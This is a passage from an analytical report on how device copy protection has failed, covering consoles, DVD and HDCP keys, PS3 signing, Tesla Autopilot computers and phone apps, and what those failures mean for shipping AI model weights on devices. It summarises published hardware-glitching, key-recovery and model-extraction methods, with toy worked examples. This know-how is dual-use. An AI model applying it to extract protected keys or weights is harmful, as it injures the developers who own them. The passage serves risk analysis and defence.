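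In March 2026 Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss, which uses two brief drops in supply voltage. The first makes the processor skip the loop that switches on memory protection. The second disturbs the routine that copies a header from flash, so the processor jumps into data the attacker wrote there. Each works about once in a hundred tries, so both work in the same try about once in 10,000. Gaasedelen couldn't see inside the chip and had to infer what it was doing from its power use and flash traffic.

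Finding the right timing took millions of restarts. At one second per restart, each million would take nearly twelve days. Once the timing was known, 10,000 tries would take under three hours at the same rate, and other people could use the same settings. The twelve years therefore apply only to the first break.

*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that the attack gives access to the security processor, allowing games and firmware to be decrypted. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update because it is in the silicon. Microsoft can still limit the damage because the exploit works only on the original console, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*.

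Good engineering probably explains much, but not all, of the twelve years. Since 2016 Microsoft has let owners run their own software in a developer mode, which removed one reason people had for attacking the first Xbox. Many of the console's games also came out on PCs, where they were easier to copy. Nobody can tell how much of the twelve years was due to the console's security and how much to attackers' weaker motives.

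### Failures that had nothing to do with hiding

Three of the nine cases say little about whether a chip can hold a secret.

The best-known case is CSS, the DVD encryption system. In 1999 a Norwegian group, Masters of Reverse Engineering, found a player key in a software DVD player made by Xing Technologies. Tech Insider's *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch* reports that Xing had not encrypted its key, though licensees were required to. Widescreen Review reports that this key helped the group work out as many as 170 others, so excluding Xing's key from new discs would have achieved nothing.

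The CSS cipher was so weak that attackers could have decrypted the films even if no player key had leaked. On 27 October 1999, according to the *Informal DeCSS History Timeline*, Frank Stevenson posted code that defeated CSS without any player key. Each disc carried a scrambled copy of its own key so that a player could check whether it had decrypted the key correctly, and an attacker could use the same copy to test guesses. The key had 40 bits, partly to satisfy American export rules, so there were about a trillion possible keys. Stevenson's *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999) showed that flaws in the cipher cut the work to about 34 million steps, which took a 450 MHz computer less than 18 seconds.

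HDCP failed because of the way its licensing body generated keys. Each device has a public list v of 40 zeros and ones and a private list u of 40 large numbers. Two devices, A and B, exchange their public lists and calculate the same shared key:

K = u_A · v_B = u_B · v_A

Here the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. The two sides agree because the licensing body calculates every private list from the public one with the same secret table S, as u = S·v. Suppose each list has two entries and S has rows (3, 5) and (5, 2). A device with v = (1, 0) gets u = (3, 5), and one with v = (0, 1) gets u = (5, 2). Both devices compute 5 as their shared key, but anyone who extracts both private lists knows all of S.

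Recovering the secret HDCP table takes keys from 40 suitable devices. In *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001), Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues calculated that 40 random devices would be enough about 30% of the time, and 50 devices 99.9% of the time. Attackers didn't have to open any devices, because a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000. With the table, they could also create new keys that weren't on any blacklist. HDCP's designers had made up their own method so that the circuit would need fewer than 10,000 logic gates.

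In September 2010 someone published the master key for HDCP, the copy protection used on HDMI video links, and Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* quotes an Intel spokesman confirming that it worked. The immediate harm was limited because using the key took custom hardware, according to an account quoted in Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked*. The film industry seems to have carried on as planned, according to Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*. Model developers who derive each device's wrapping key from one master key should use a keyed hash such as HMAC, because then no number of device keys reveals anything useful about the master.

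The PlayStation 3 failed in yet another way, because the most important key was never in the console. Sony signed software with a private key at its own offices, and each console needed only the public key to check the signature. Sony used ECDSA, the signature method that Intel's attestation keys also use, and in December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had repeated the secret number k, which should be new for every signature. With two signatures (r, s₁) and (r, s₂) on messages whose hashes are z₁ and z₂, anyone can calculate

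k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

and k gives away the private key d, as it did in the attack on Intel's processors. In a toy version where arithmetic wraps around at 11, take r = 2, hashes 4 and 7, and signatures 1 and 2. Then k = (4 − 7)/(1 − 2) = 3 and d = (1·3 − 4)/2, which is 5 when −1 wraps around to 10. A tamper-proof box around the key would have made no difference.

Encrypted weights carry a similar risk because AES-GCM also needs a fresh starting number for every file encrypted with the same key. If a developer reuses a starting number for two versions of a model, the two files share a keystream, and anyone who has both can learn something about the weights.

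### Models taken from cars

Tesla's Autopilot computer is the closest of these cases to the problem of shipping valuable weights. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on the third-generation computer, which had been in cars since 2019, at the CCC hackers' congress in Germany. They used a voltage fault to gain full control and extracted, among other things, a key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers.

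In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues then attacked the fourth-generation computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. When the computer starts, it compares the hash of a certificate in its flash chip with a hash fixed in the processor. The team replaced the certificate with its own and dropped the voltage during the comparison. On the one chip they measured, this worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once every six seconds at 33 attempts a second. The attack was mostly the same as on the older computer, and they found no new defences against it.

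A Tesla car asks a Tesla server for the weights, and the server sends the content key encrypted for that car's computer. A coprocessor decrypts the content key, encrypts it again under a key tied to the chip and stores it in flash. The decrypted weights exist only in protected memory inside the neural processor. But before the coprocessor encrypted the content key again, it briefly held the decrypted key in ordinary memory, where attackers who controlled the coprocessor could read it. The researchers list the content key among the keys an attacker can extract.

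The chip's own root key does not seem to have been extracted. The cryptographic circuit loads it directly into a key slot, a register that software can use but not read. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend using such slots wherever possible. This result is more encouraging than most of the others because it suggests a specific repair. If the content key had also been loaded directly into a slot, controlling the software would not have been enough to read it, though an attacker might still have made the chip use it.

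CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes an unpatchable flaw in the permanent start-up code of every NVIDIA Tegra X2 chip. The speaker found it while attacking a headset whose maker had switched off the servers needed for activation. The exploit also worked on two older Tesla computers that used the same chip, the second generation and the revision that followed.

### Models taken from phones

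Phone apps provide a much larger sample, though their models are much less valuable. For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) didn't encrypt their models at all.

For the rest, Sun and colleagues ran the apps on a phone and searched memory for decrypted models, deliberately using simple methods. They report in their summary that this worked for 66% of the protected apps. A more detailed count in the same paper gives a lower figure of 43%, or 347 apps, which used 18 different extracted models between them. Even on the lower count, a thief with ordinary skills could take models from about 65% of all the apps that had them. The 18 models are also a clear example of "break once, run everywhere", because many apps buy face recognition or document scanning from the same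 few suppliers. Each extracted model was used by about 19 apps on average.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers also extracted the model from Google's SafetyCore, an Android component that detects sensitive images. They recovered it from the app's files without running the app. According to the paper, encrypting the file wouldn't have helped much, because most software for running models is open source. An attacker with administrator rights can easily find the function that loads the model and copy the model as it passes through.

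*THEMIS* (2025) reports that an earlier memory-copying method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a trial. The method copied some models without the input and output descriptions needed to run them. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, and the memory the tool examined was empty. Tracing the apps' calls then recovered the missing descriptions, so some of these failures would only delay a thief.

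The newest survey, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), gathered 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found readable parameters in 368. Most of the files came from firmware that anyone can download, so a thief wouldn't need a phone to get them. The survey's test for readable weights was generous, and a stricter version cuts the volume of raw weight data from 370 to 177 mebibytes.

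Apple hadn't encrypted its files, so they are not evidence that its encryption fails. They are small models that filter text messages or predict battery use, and Apple may not think them worth protecting. The same caution applies to the 602 unprotected Android apps. These surveys are good evidence that developers often skip protection, but weaker evidence about how well protection works when they try hard.

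### Locks that nobody broke and breaks that nobody published

The table lists only failures because a system that has resisted attack for ten years produces no conference talk. Nine failures would be damning if attackers had tried only nine systems, but a developer might feel fairly safe if they had tried ninety. Nobody has a reliable count of the systems that serious attackers tried and gave up on.

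Academic research doesn't fill this gap. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works. About half of the proposed defences were meant to protect the developer's intellectual property, while about a quarter of the attacks targeted it. This difference doesn't show that defenders are ahead, because a proposed defence that nobody has attacked hasn't been shown to withstand attack.

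The table is also biased in the other direction, because some successful extractions stay secret. SlySoft kept its second AACS key secret because publishing it would have destroyed the key's value. A company that has extracted a competitor's model has an even better reason to keep quiet. The table therefore leaves out unknown numbers of systems that held and systems that were broken in secret. It is still useful for seeing where systems break, but not for estimating the probability that the next one will.

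### The arithmetic of many devices

Even a small chance of failure adds up over many devices, and with weights a single extraction is enough. If each device has a chance p of someone extracting its key in a year, and the devices are independent, the chance of at least one extraction among n devices is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each device had a 0.1% chance per year of having its key extracted, the chance of at least one extraction in a year would be about 1% for ten devices and 63% for 1,000. With a million devices, it would be practically certain. Over three years, the chance would be 3% for ten devices and 95% for 1,000. To keep the yearly risk across a million cars at 1%, the yearly chance per car would have to be about one in 100 million.

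The calculation assumes independence, which is wrong in ways that can make the true risk either lower or higher.

The chance of at least one extraction can be lower than if devices failed independently, because devices of one design share their flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance this year that someone finds a practical attack on the design. If they do, each device has a 1% chance of having its key extracted, and if they don't, every device is safe. Each device's overall chance is still 0.1%. But with 1,000 devices, the chance of at least one extraction is about 10% instead of 63%, because there is a 90% chance that no one finds an attack. With ten devices it is still about 1%.

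The total risk can be higher because the risk per device isn't fixed. Selling a million units attracts more attackers and lets them share tools. Attackers also choose their targets. Suppose nine of ten servers each have a 0.1% risk of key extraction, and the tenth belongs to a customer with a 20% chance of extracting the key. The total risk is then about 21%, and nearly all of it comes from the tenth server.

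Attackers may not see a small deployment as small, because a developer with ten servers may be using a processor that thousands of other companies also bought. Researchers developed TEE.fail and BadFuse on machines in their own laboratories, and the flaw in Tesla's older computers was found through a headset that used the same chip. A developer with a small deployment would do better to ask how many people own the same chip, and how hostile its most hostile customer is, than to count its own machines.

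### Whether this carries over to weights

In 2002 Biddle and colleagues expected that some users would always extract widely sold content and that others would copy it if that was possible and interesting. They noted that most copy protection until then had lasted months or years, but only because it protected things of little interest. The only system that protected something valuable, the one for DVD video, was broken soon after compression and cheap storage made it practical to share films.

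This fits the cases since then reasonably well. The Xbox One lasted twelve years and HDCP ten partly because attackers had easier ways to get the same games and films. Attackers have no easier source for a leading model's weights unless the developer publishes them.

Copy-protected media and model weights are most alike in that both ship as identical copies, and a stolen copy works without the protection. Weights are harder to protect in one respect. AACS could exclude a player from future films, and a pay-television company can change its broadcast keys every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues observed that a broadcaster's exposure to piracy grows with the number of customers who share a key. But a model is a single item that all customers share, and the developer can't recall it.

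Their argument also depends on how easily copies spread. They thought weak protection could work well if users were isolated from one another, and that even sophisticated protection would fail if files spread instantly. Size is no longer much of an obstacle, since a terabyte takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. But a one-terabyte model needs about ten data-centre GPUs to run, which most people don't have. Unlike a leaked film, which anyone with a television can watch, a leaked large model would at first be useful mainly to companies, governments and criminals with money, though one of them could make it smaller and pass it on.

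Biddle and colleagues didn't apply their argument to industrial secrets, and they thought companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. For ten servers in locked rooms at identified banks, the console record is a good guide to which parts fail, such as a check that a voltage fault can skip or a key that passes through readable memory, but a poor guide to how often they fail. For a model in a million phones or cars, there is little reason to expect a better result than the film industry had.

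The best argument against taking the record too pessimistically is that five of the nine systems in the table lasted at least four years. Developers replace their leading models often, and a three-year-old model has usually lost most of its commercial value.

However, attackers can begin working on a chip when it first goes on sale, and a developer may load new weights onto it for years afterwards. Tesla's third-generation computer had been on the market for four years when the Berlin team broke into it, but the weights inside could have been weeks old. A developer should therefore compare the useful life of its model with the time left before someone breaks the hardware, which nobody knows. Someone who has kept the encrypted file can also decrypt it after the hardware is broken. Old weights may have little commercial value by then, but they can still be dangerous if the model could help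 someone do harm once its refusals have been trained away.

Most of the attackers in the table were hobbyists, students and academics with small budgets, often working in their spare time, so their results are a lower bound on what a better-funded attacker could do. No government appears in these cases, probably because governments had little use for a games console, but some may well want the weights of a leading model. Such a government could pay for the laboratory work that Huang ruled out, on several chips at once. It could also bribe an employee with access to the key server, and twenty-five years of attacks on consoles provide no evidence about bribery.
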